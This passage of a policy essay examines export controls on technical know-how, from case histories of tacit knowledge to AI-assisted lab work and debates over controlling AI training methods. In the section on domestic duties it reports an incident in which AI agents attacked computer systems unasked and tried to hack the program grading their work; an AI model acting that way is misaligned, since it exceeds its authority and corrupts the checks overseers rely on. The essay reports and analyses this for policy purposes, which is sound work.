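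The 2024 audit also covered BIS's ordinary licensing decisions. The auditors sampled 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved in fiscal 2018 to 2022 and found none that broke the regulations. They put the margin of error at zero, which is too low. If a random sample of 76 licenses contains no errors, the error rate among all 17,801 could still be about 3 percent, or roughly 500 licenses. The auditors checked whether officials had followed their procedures, not what recipients did with the technology. The sample period ended a week before the exemption began, so the results can't be used to judge the exemption's effects.

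BIS has exempted deemed exports from some new controls, but not all. In a September 2024 rule, it introduced a few deemed export requirements for quantum computers, aerospace technology and the development or production of integrated circuits.

### Recent license counts and staffing

BIS processed 37,943 license applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023, averaging 38 days each. It approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent and denied 2 percent. In calendar year 2025 it processed about 30,500, averaging 62 days each, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. These totals mostly cover goods, so they indicate the licensing officers' overall workload but little else about deemed exports.

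The chip industry reports longer waits. Its trade association calculated an average wait of 76 days for chip exports to allies in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, seven of the 20 companies that answered (35 percent) cited delays in deemed export licenses. All 20 came from a group with an interest in faster licensing.

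BIS had 585 positions in fiscal 2024, after an increase of 182, or 45 percent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). The total includes unfilled posts and jobs outside licensing. BIS has since lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff*, while its latest annual report describes a large increase in enforcement staff. More investigators could catch more violations, but slower licensing gives employers another reason to avoid applying.

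### Transfers nobody reported

Licensing records do not show when an employer shares controlled know-how without applying for a license. John Reece Roth, for example, never obtained a license to share his drone data with his Chinese student, and the transfer became known only through the criminal case. When an employer does apply, the application describes what the employer plans to teach, not what the employee learned or later told someone abroad. The records also omit transfers that need no license, including everything Chinese engineers learn under the 2022 exemption.

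Prosecutions add little information. According to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a 2006 report by the government's counterintelligence chief found that only one deemed export case had ever gone to trial, partly because such violations are hard to prove. The committee also noted that most of the export violations that it knew of, across all types, involved American citizens, whom the deemed export rule does not cover.

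In 2011 GAO suggested that Commerce could better estimate the number of missing licenses by sampling H-1B visa holders in fields such as electronics and biotechnology and checking whether their employers should have applied for a license. Commerce agreed. The government had also just changed the visa form to make employers state whether the job required an export license, but the immigration agency could not track the answers electronically.

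A properly drawn sample would give a violation rate, which GAO's comparison of visas and licenses could not. That rate would show how often required licenses were missing, but it would not measure the resulting damage. An engineer whose employer forgot to apply may never tell anyone abroad what she knows, and an engineer with a valid license may take everything she has learned to a foreign laboratory.

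## Case histories of know-how that spread or failed to spread

Histories of particular technologies can trace know-how further than licensing records can, into the laboratory or factory that tried to use it. They are most informative when it is clear whether the recipient obtained documents, parts, experienced people, or practice alongside someone who could already do the work.

### Copying a laser

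In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory in Quebec announced a powerful gas laser, the TEA laser. Articles soon described how to build one, and laboratories in the United States and Britain tried to copy it. The British sociologist Harry Collins visited many of them and asked where they got their information.

Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory got a TEA laser to work from written sources alone, or with help from a go-between who had never built one. The successful teams had all dealt with someone who had a working laser, usually through repeated visits and telephone calls.

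Collins later gave an example in an interview with Physics Today. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, and someone working only from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, making the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. Circuit diagrams do not show where parts go, so this detail was missing even though nobody was hiding it. Some scientists did protect their lead by answering visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything the visitors had not asked about.

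In a second, much slower case, Russian physicists measured how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating once set in motion, which matters for detecting gravitational waves. Western laboratories did not match the result until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Trust also played a part, because a physicist who cannot reproduce a result has to decide whether to keep trying or conclude that the original was wrong.

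These are good studies of how copying works, because the scientists had published their results and had little reason to hide their difficulties. They fit the Bucy report's view that active contact transfers more than documents do. A government that wanted to hold back the laser would have gained more by restricting visits than articles. But some of the missing knowledge could have been written down and simply hadn't been. Once someone noticed that the wire must be short, he could say so in the next article, and a determined team might have discovered this by trial and error.

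### Nuclear weapons design as a skill

A skill that passes mainly from person to person can disappear. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers described their work as a matter of judgment that newcomers took years to learn from older colleagues, even with good computer programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if governments stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, this judgment would die out with the people who had it. A later government would have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had kept the documents.

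They also pointed to the first attempts to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed four years after the war to test its own. Britain took until 1952, although British scientists had worked on the American project. These delays are weak evidence about tacit knowledge because both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists money, processing plants and institutions that can manage large construction projects among the other requirements, and a shortage of any of these can be mistaken for a lack of skill.

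In 2009, GAO reported that the agency responsible for American warheads had struggled to make a material it needed to refurbish an old design. The agency had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s, and almost all of those workers had since retired or left. It eventually recovered the process, after at least a year's delay and tens of millions of dollars in extra costs. The skill had faded within about two decades, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have predicted, but a wealthy organization was able to recover it.

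Nautilus, however, describes a 1960s experiment in which the Livermore laboratory in California recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one using only unclassified sources. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. So a few capable physicists could get quite far without an experienced colleague.

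When the three physicists proposed a test, Livermore's experts worked out what the result would have been and told them. A real country starting from nothing would have had to run the tests itself. The physicists also built nothing, so the experiment is evidence about design, not about the manufacturing skill that Bucy's task force valued most.

### Biological programs that had money and staff

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program ran for decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Iraq's program was much smaller but had the backing of an oil-rich government. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, asks why such programs achieved less than their resources would suggest. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and used archives on several other programs.

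In a 2012 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that organization matters as much as individual skill in a bioweapons program, which can gather the right information and experts and still fail if its people don't combine what they know. Soviet secrecy rules kept scientists at one site from learning what colleagues elsewhere were doing, and researchers often handed work to production plants that had no part in developing it. To transfer a process between Soviet sites, managers had to move experienced staff as well as documents. In Iraq, political pressure for quick results discouraged scientists from admitting problems and solving them together.

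Secrecy thus also hindered the governments that relied on it. The compartmentalization that kept out foreign spies also kept Soviet scientists from teaching one another. An export control that forces a foreign program into hiding may slow that program in the same way, even if the program still obtains a particular document. The control could also slow the country that imposes it if employers respond by separating their own engineers.

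Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is persuasive for the programs she studied, but it is hard to separate from other explanations. Iraq's program ended after a war and years of inspections, so nobody knows how far it would have got with more time. The Soviet program also had successes, and the book's description of it in a chapter title as "failed integration" does not mean it was harmless.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge

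Gas centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe worked on them as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union released him in 1956, he reproduced the machine at the University of Virginia, largely from memory. European programs later built on the same work.

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Khan visited Urenco's plant at Almelo and helped translate confidential documents about its centrifuges. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and knowledge of which companies supplied the parts.

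Khan therefore had documents, some practice and a list of suppliers, and he soon led a well-funded national project. Pakistani buyers ordered equipment from European firms, often as separate items that needed no license at the time. Khan still wrote to former Dutch colleagues for more technical details, which suggests that his documents had gaps, as Collins would have expected. Pakistan was making highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

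A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983 for trying to obtain secret information by letter, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had never properly received the summons. Officials may have had an earlier chance to stop him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Netherlands had let Khan go because the CIA wanted to keep watching him. If Lubbers is right, the transfer was partly a failure of policy and may have been preventable.

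Khan's network later sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and the buyers had very different results. Iran first bought from the network in 1987 and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in reactors. North Korea showed an American visitor a large enrichment hall in 2010. Libya bought designs, parts and complete machines starting in the late 1990s, but it had done little with them when it gave up its program in December 2003.

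A shortage of skilled engineers is one plausible reason for Libya's failure, since the other two countries had more of them. Libya also had less time, and American and allied officials intercepted a shipment of parts in 2003. The physicist R. Scott Kemp, writing in *International Security* in 2014, doubted that a lack of know-how is a lasting barrier. He found that several countries had developed basic centrifuges with small teams and little foreign help. If he is right, Khan saved Pakistan years of work, but Pakistan might have managed without him.

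### Engineers who moved to Chinese chipmakers

Chipmaking depends on long sequences of exact steps, so an engineer who has already made a process work is valuable to a company trying to catch up. Chinese firms have recruited such engineers from Taiwan and South Korea for more than 20 years. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, sued its Chinese rival SMIC in 2003. TSMC alleged that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and had asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million, and TSMC later won a second dispute.

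Liang Mong-song, the best-known example, left his job as a senior research director at TSMC in 2009 and later joined Samsung in South Korea. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, but he had already been there for about four years. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, which was struggling to get beyond the 28-nanometer generation (a smaller number means a more advanced chip).

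SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometer chips in late 2019, and by 2022 outside analysts had found a chip it had made with a 7-nanometer process. In a resignation letter in December 2020, Liang, who ended up staying, wrote that his team had developed in three years what would take most companies ten. He had an interest in saying so, but SMIC did advance quickly, and it did so without the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls kept out of China.

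Liang relied on the trained staff, equipment and extensive state support that SMIC already had. Another Chinese company, HSMC in Wuhan, hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had once run research at TSMC. HSMC ran out of money and collapsed without producing a commercial chip. The two cases suggest that an experienced leader can greatly speed up an organization that is nearly ready, but cannot substitute for such an organization. Bucy's task force had said much the same about recipients of know-how.

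South Korean cases more often involve both people and documents. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. They alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of process steps by hand, which avoided the electronic trail that downloading would have left. Such notes are much more useful to an engineer who knows the process, because he remembers what they leave out.

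The American deemed export rule would have applied to few of these moves, because the engineers learned their skills in their own countries, mostly as employees and citizens, and then changed jobs. To prevent such moves, governments have to restrict employment or travel, or rely on contracts and trade-secret law, which TSMC used. The lawsuits cost SMIC money and delayed Liang, but the engineers kept their knowledge.

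### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's specialized chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training AI models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

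Prosecutors charged Ding, a former Google engineer, with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, but with no export control offense. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that his conduct will benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found evidence only that Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

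Ding's seven theft convictions stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

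Trade-secret law suited this case because it does not depend on a control list. Prosecutors had to prove that the information was valuable because Google kept it secret, and that Ding took it for his own or someone else's benefit, knowing that this would harm Google. An export case would have required proof that particular files contained listed technology and that Ding had sent them, or tried to send them, to China or to a foreign person. The theft was complete once he put the files in his own account, whether or not anyone in China ever opened them.

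Trade-secret law, however, protects know-how only when the owner wants to keep it secret. Edler Industries and Loral were willing to help their foreign customers, so no one had stolen anything, and only export law restricted them. Trade-secret law also doesn't help once a company has published its methods. The light sentence may also limit deterrence. John Reece Roth received four years for his export violations, although differences between the two cases could explain his longer sentence.

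It is hard to tell from Ding's case whether such documents are enough to build a supercomputer. The judge described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. There is no public evidence that Ding's company built anything with the files. A large Chinese AI company with experienced engineers might have got much more out of the same 2,000 pages.

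### The cases nobody knows about

Historians can write only about transfers that someone discovered. According to Adalja (2015) in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs and on the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Historians know about these programs from defectors, inspectors' reports, court records or open archives. A competent program that stayed secret would be missing from the known cases, so they may make failure look more common than it is.

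Governments have kept large weapons programs hidden for long periods. Western intelligence learned how big the Soviet biological weapons program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before announcing in 1993 that they had existed. But the historical record can also overstate how often know-how spreads. Khan is famous because he succeeded, while engineers who took documents home and achieved nothing with them seldom appear in histories.

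The witnesses have their own interests. A retired weapons designer who says his craft takes years to learn is probably sincere, but the claim also makes him seem more important. And when a laboratory has the documents and still fails, an observer can always conclude afterwards that it lacked tacit knowledge, something nobody had written down. To avoid this circular reasoning, a researcher has to decide in advance what help each group will get and then compare the results, as recent trials of AI assistance have tried to do.

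### Coaching from AI models

An AI model might remove part of the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. Collins's laser builders needed someone who could answer their questions, and a model can do that at any hour. It can also look at a photograph of the bench and, at least in principle, point out that the wire is too long. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was skeptical in January 2024. According to George Mason University's summary of her views (2024), new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create.

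Models have since improved greatly. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result did not show whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

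The main measure was how many people finished a core set of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

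So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a slight disadvantage or a large gain, but it makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely for these people and models.

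The participants' habits help explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a correct movement or a healthy culture looks like. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models had no pictures of their work to check for mistakes. The models' answers on one of the harder tasks were also often wrong, which a beginner may not notice.

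One result is also evidence against the tacit-knowledge barrier itself. Biologists traditionally learn from a mentor how to grow cells, and the researchers expected beginners to find it difficult, but more than half succeeded without a mentor or AI. For some skills, good videos and repeated practice may already replace much of the personal contact that Collins's laboratories needed.

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology questions and computer exercises. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favor the beginners. The models working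 alone often did better than the beginners who used them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could provide.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has also reported bigger effects than Hong and colleagues found. Access to AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one demanding laboratory procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, but the internal studies suggest that the small effect in Hong and colleagues' trial may not hold for other tasks or other kinds of help.

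No public trial of similar size appears to have repeated the experiment with the models of 2026, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues also did not test experienced scientists, who could ask better questions and recognize wrong answers. In the older cases, know-how most helped people who could nearly do the work already, such as the engineers at SMIC. A trial with beginners may therefore miss the recipients who would gain the most. The study by Zhang and colleagues is probably the closer comparison for AI research, which people do mainly on computers and without hands-on laboratory skills.

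## Arguments over controlling the know-how of AI research

American controls on AI have so far applied to models, restricting the export of their weights or, in the letter that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, foreigners' access to them. The methods companies use to train models are know-how in the older sense, and AI systems do a growing share of the work of finding those methods.

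### One discovery and five events

Suppose an AI agent at an American company runs several thousand small experiments over a weekend. It finds a way of ordering training data that cuts the computing needed for a given level of performance by 30 percent, and writes a ten-page report.

The report is probably technology in the legal sense, because it contains information needed to develop a certain kind of software. But the control list has no entry for AI training know-how. In January 2025 BIS created an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but it did not cover training methods, and BIS has since removed it. The report therefore belongs to a residual category called EAR99. Technology in this category normally needs a license only if it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted organization or a forbidden use such as weapons work. BIS could also require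 a license for a specific transaction, without issuing a general rule, by sending the company an is-informed letter.

The company first uses the method to train its next model. This is not a transfer, because no foreign person has learned anything. Other agents may also read the report, because a computer program is not a person under the EAR. If the company trains the model in a data center abroad, sending the method there in readable form is an export, but it normally needs no license.

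Next, a Chinese colleague on a temporary work visa reads the report in California. This release of technology is a deemed export to China, but the company needs no license because the technology is unlisted.

The company then publishes the method. Published information is outside the EAR, so the company needs no permission, and a laboratory anywhere may use the method. Before publication, the method was subject to the EAR only because the company was keeping it secret.

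Suppose instead that the company never publishes the method, but a customer abroad asks its model how to train a model more cheaply, and the answer describes the method. A written answer is an exchange of technology, much like an email, so the company has probably exported the method even though no employee chose to reveal it. BIS's opinions on cloud computing would help the company only if the model had used the method to do the customer's work without describing it.

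Finally, an agent in a foreign laboratory finds the same method through its own experiments. Nobody in the United States has sent anything, so there is no export to license.

| Event | Is it a transfer? | License needed now? | License needed if BIS listed the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company uses the method itself | No | No | No |
| A foreign colleague reads the report | Yes | Normally not | Yes, for some nationalities |
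| The company publishes the method | Not one the EAR control | No | No, unless BIS narrowed the exclusion for published work |
| The model explains it to a customer abroad | Probably | Normally not | Yes, for some countries |
| A foreign laboratory's agent rediscovers it | No | No | No |

A transfer rule applies only when an American sender passes know-how to a foreign recipient, so BIS could not cover a company's internal use of a method, or a rival's rediscovery of it, by adding an entry to the list. Yet the company gets most of the benefit from internal use, including a better model to look for the next method, and a rival could catch up through rediscovery without breaking any rule.

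### Keeping algorithmic advances secret

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that American AI companies protected their research secrets so badly that China could easily steal them. He thought a lead in algorithms could be as valuable as a much larger computing cluster, and that the companies were giving this lead away.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, gives figures that support his concern. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the agent's 30 percent saving equals about four months of the field's ordinary progress. A thief can use a stolen training method for every model he trains afterwards, whereas stolen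 weights give him only one model, which soon becomes outdated. Bucy's task force had drawn the same distinction between buying a jet engine and learning to make one.

The RAND study takes no position on which methods companies should keep secret, but describes how hard it would be to protect them. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, while methods are also in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are short. Participants in the study's workshop thought that one as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Thieves can also gain from learning what failed, because they can avoid repeating the experiments. Judge Warren worried that the hydrogen bomb article would help its readers in the same way.

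Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, the first two of which are ordinary good practice. The fifth is meant to withstand most of the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Researchers at that level could not work remotely or travel freely, and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments. That restriction would be hard on AI researchers, who often combine ideas from several areas. Similar barriers kept Soviet bioweapons scientists from learning from one another.

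The experts in the study mostly agreed that strong measures against powerful states were necessary and would be costly, but disagreed about whether they were worth the cost. The study is better evidence about how secrets leak than about how secrecy affects research, because only one of its 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research and most of the others worked in security.

Export control would add little where a company already wants to keep its methods secret. It would matter more where an American owner is willing to sell, as Edler Industries was. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes a current example in which American firms produce training data and sell it to Chinese laboratories, which use it to improve their models. He argues that the government could stop these sales under existing law.

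### The value of openness

If the company publishes the agent's method, outside researchers can check whether it works and whether it has side effects, such as making the model more willing to deceive users. Other companies can also adopt the method if it makes models safer. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, counts on such adoption in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants safety techniques to spread through publication as part of what he calls a "Race to the Top".

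One of the RAND study's own examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a good argument for openness. The method trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival who stole it before publication would have gained an advantage in every later generation of models. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017, so academics and competing companies could study its flaws and improve it.

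The method in this example made models better behaved and more useful at once, so its inventors could not have published only the part that improved safety. Publishing a method also makes it available to every rival on the same day.

Openness also helps AI companies recruit, because many of their researchers are foreign. If BIS listed training methods, a company might need a license before some members of a team could read their colleagues' results. The concern that led BIS to exempt deemed exports from its 2022 chip controls applies at least as strongly to AI research, because a team may need a new method within days of its discovery, while a license usually takes weeks.

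Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues on commercial grounds that the United States should use its technological lead to spread its technology so widely that others come to depend on it, rather than restrict it. This argument supports selling access to models better than it supports publishing how to train them, since customers who can train good models themselves have less reason to depend on American ones.

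### Anthropic's redactions

A company can also withhold know-how without a government order. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff interviewed employees and saw internal data that outsiders don't normally see, including measurements of training runs and scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

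Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

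These terms are better than publishing nothing, but they leave readers dependent on METR's judgment. METR cautioned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion would help most in such cases. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, while Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He accepted the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

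In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can hardly settle such a disagreement without seeing the data.

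In late November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, writing that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but that the company could still show it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11.

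Anthropic's stated reason resembles the purpose of an export control, which is to keep others from catching up. But Anthropic made the decision itself, without a statute or a licensing officer, and it benefits commercially when its competitors learn less. Since it had both safety and commercial reasons to redact, outsiders cannot tell how much each counted.

A legal control on training know-how could make this kind of oversight harder. If the full report describes training methods, sending it to London is already an export, though it doesn't normally need a license. If BIS listed such methods, METR's foreign staff might need licenses to do their work, and a company that did not want to share its data could cite the law as a reason.

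### Controlling computing power instead

A government can also restrict the chips needed to use ideas, rather than the ideas themselves. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and that cannot be sent by email. In an essay on American and Chinese leadership in AI, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing advanced models and says export controls have helped preserve democracies' lead in computing power. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that China's best models lag American ones by several months or more. It attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power partly to American export controls and partly to a lack of capital.

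Automated research strengthens this argument in two ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method is of little use to a laboratory that cannot afford to train a large model. When AI agents do the research, the number of chips a laboratory has also limits how many agents it can run, so chip controls can slow its efforts to rediscover a method as well as to copy one.

Better algorithms gradually weaken a limit on computing. Suppose a control leaves a rival with a tenth of the computing that the leader used to train a particular model. If the computing needed to train such a model keeps halving every eight months and the rival learns of the improvements, it can match that model after about 27 months with no additional chips. The leader will have improved too, so the rival may still be behind. A chip control can therefore preserve a lead for a long time, but it can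 only delay a rival in acquiring a particular dangerous capability. The calculation assumes that an average from past language models will continue to hold, and automated research could make the real delay much shorter.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors at chipmakers' expense. Its argument could still be right, but limiting foreigners' access to chips does not restrict how American companies use theirs.

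### Duties on whoever runs the research

A domestic duty would apply to the company in the worked example as soon as its agent started working, even if no foreigner learned of the method. The government could require the company to assess the risks of automated research, admit inspectors, or limit how fast it uses each new model to build the next one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives an example of the danger such duties address. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worries that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic harm. A license requirement for exporting know-how would not have prevented the incident, because the danger came from the agents' actions rather than from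 foreigners acquiring knowledge.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to have continuing access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. In his November essay he proposed that legislation should cover five things:

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- the overall pace of the most advanced AI.

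A 2025 California law, SB 53, had already introduced a modest duty of this kind. It required large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models.

Duties like these would also raise fewer free-speech problems than requiring a license to publish, because they regulate what a company does with its computers. An inspector would not have to decide whether a conversation had revealed something or which country had received it. But the inspector would need to see the evidence that companies are most reluctant to share, as METR's assessment showed.

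Anthropic has begun a voluntary version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later models. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days but said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It said no incident prompted the delay, and that the extra time had helped its staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

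Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the critical stage of self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half. These figures probably overstate the delay, because the company can continue its research with older models while it waits.

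A more basic objection is that an American duty would not bind laboratories abroad. If American companies slowed down alone, foreign ones could catch up and then develop the same systems with fewer precautions. Amodei shares this concern and rejects a complete halt partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to negotiate with China about safety while keeping its export controls. He also acknowledges that some forms of coordination among companies in democratic countries would be legally difficult without government support.

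### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement about secrecy depends on how fast a rival would find the same methods on its own. If a foreign laboratory would need six months to rediscover the agent's method, even perfect secrecy would delay it by only six months. If rediscovery would take three years and the method would otherwise leak after one, better security could delay the laboratory by up to two more years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think both situations occur, since some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

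*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a report by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group, argues that rediscovery is slow. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and the group thinks a regular cycle of copying from American models explains this better than independent research does. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, agreed that copying helps Chinese companies and that American secrets are vulnerable to spies and hackers. But she described Chinese engineers as innovative and warned against basing policy on the assumption that they only steal.

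Toner's position fits the evidence better. A steady lag could come from copying, but it could also come from capable researchers who have fewer chips, or who read the same papers and hire from the same companies. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, without publishing its training method. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a comparable model in January 2025 and published its method. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so the case does not prove independent discovery, but it shows that an important secret can lose much of its value within months once customers can see that something works.

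Automated research could shorten this time further, because agents can test many more ideas than people can. Agents in different countries were also trained on much of the same published research, so they may try the same ideas. No public study appears to have measured how often laboratories rediscover one another's unpublished methods, and neither side has a good estimate.

The positions also depend on how much of the know-how is tacit. The more of it is tacit, the less a leaked report reveals and the more effective limits on employment and visits can be. Some AI know-how is clearly tacit, since a full training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code that only a few engineers understand.

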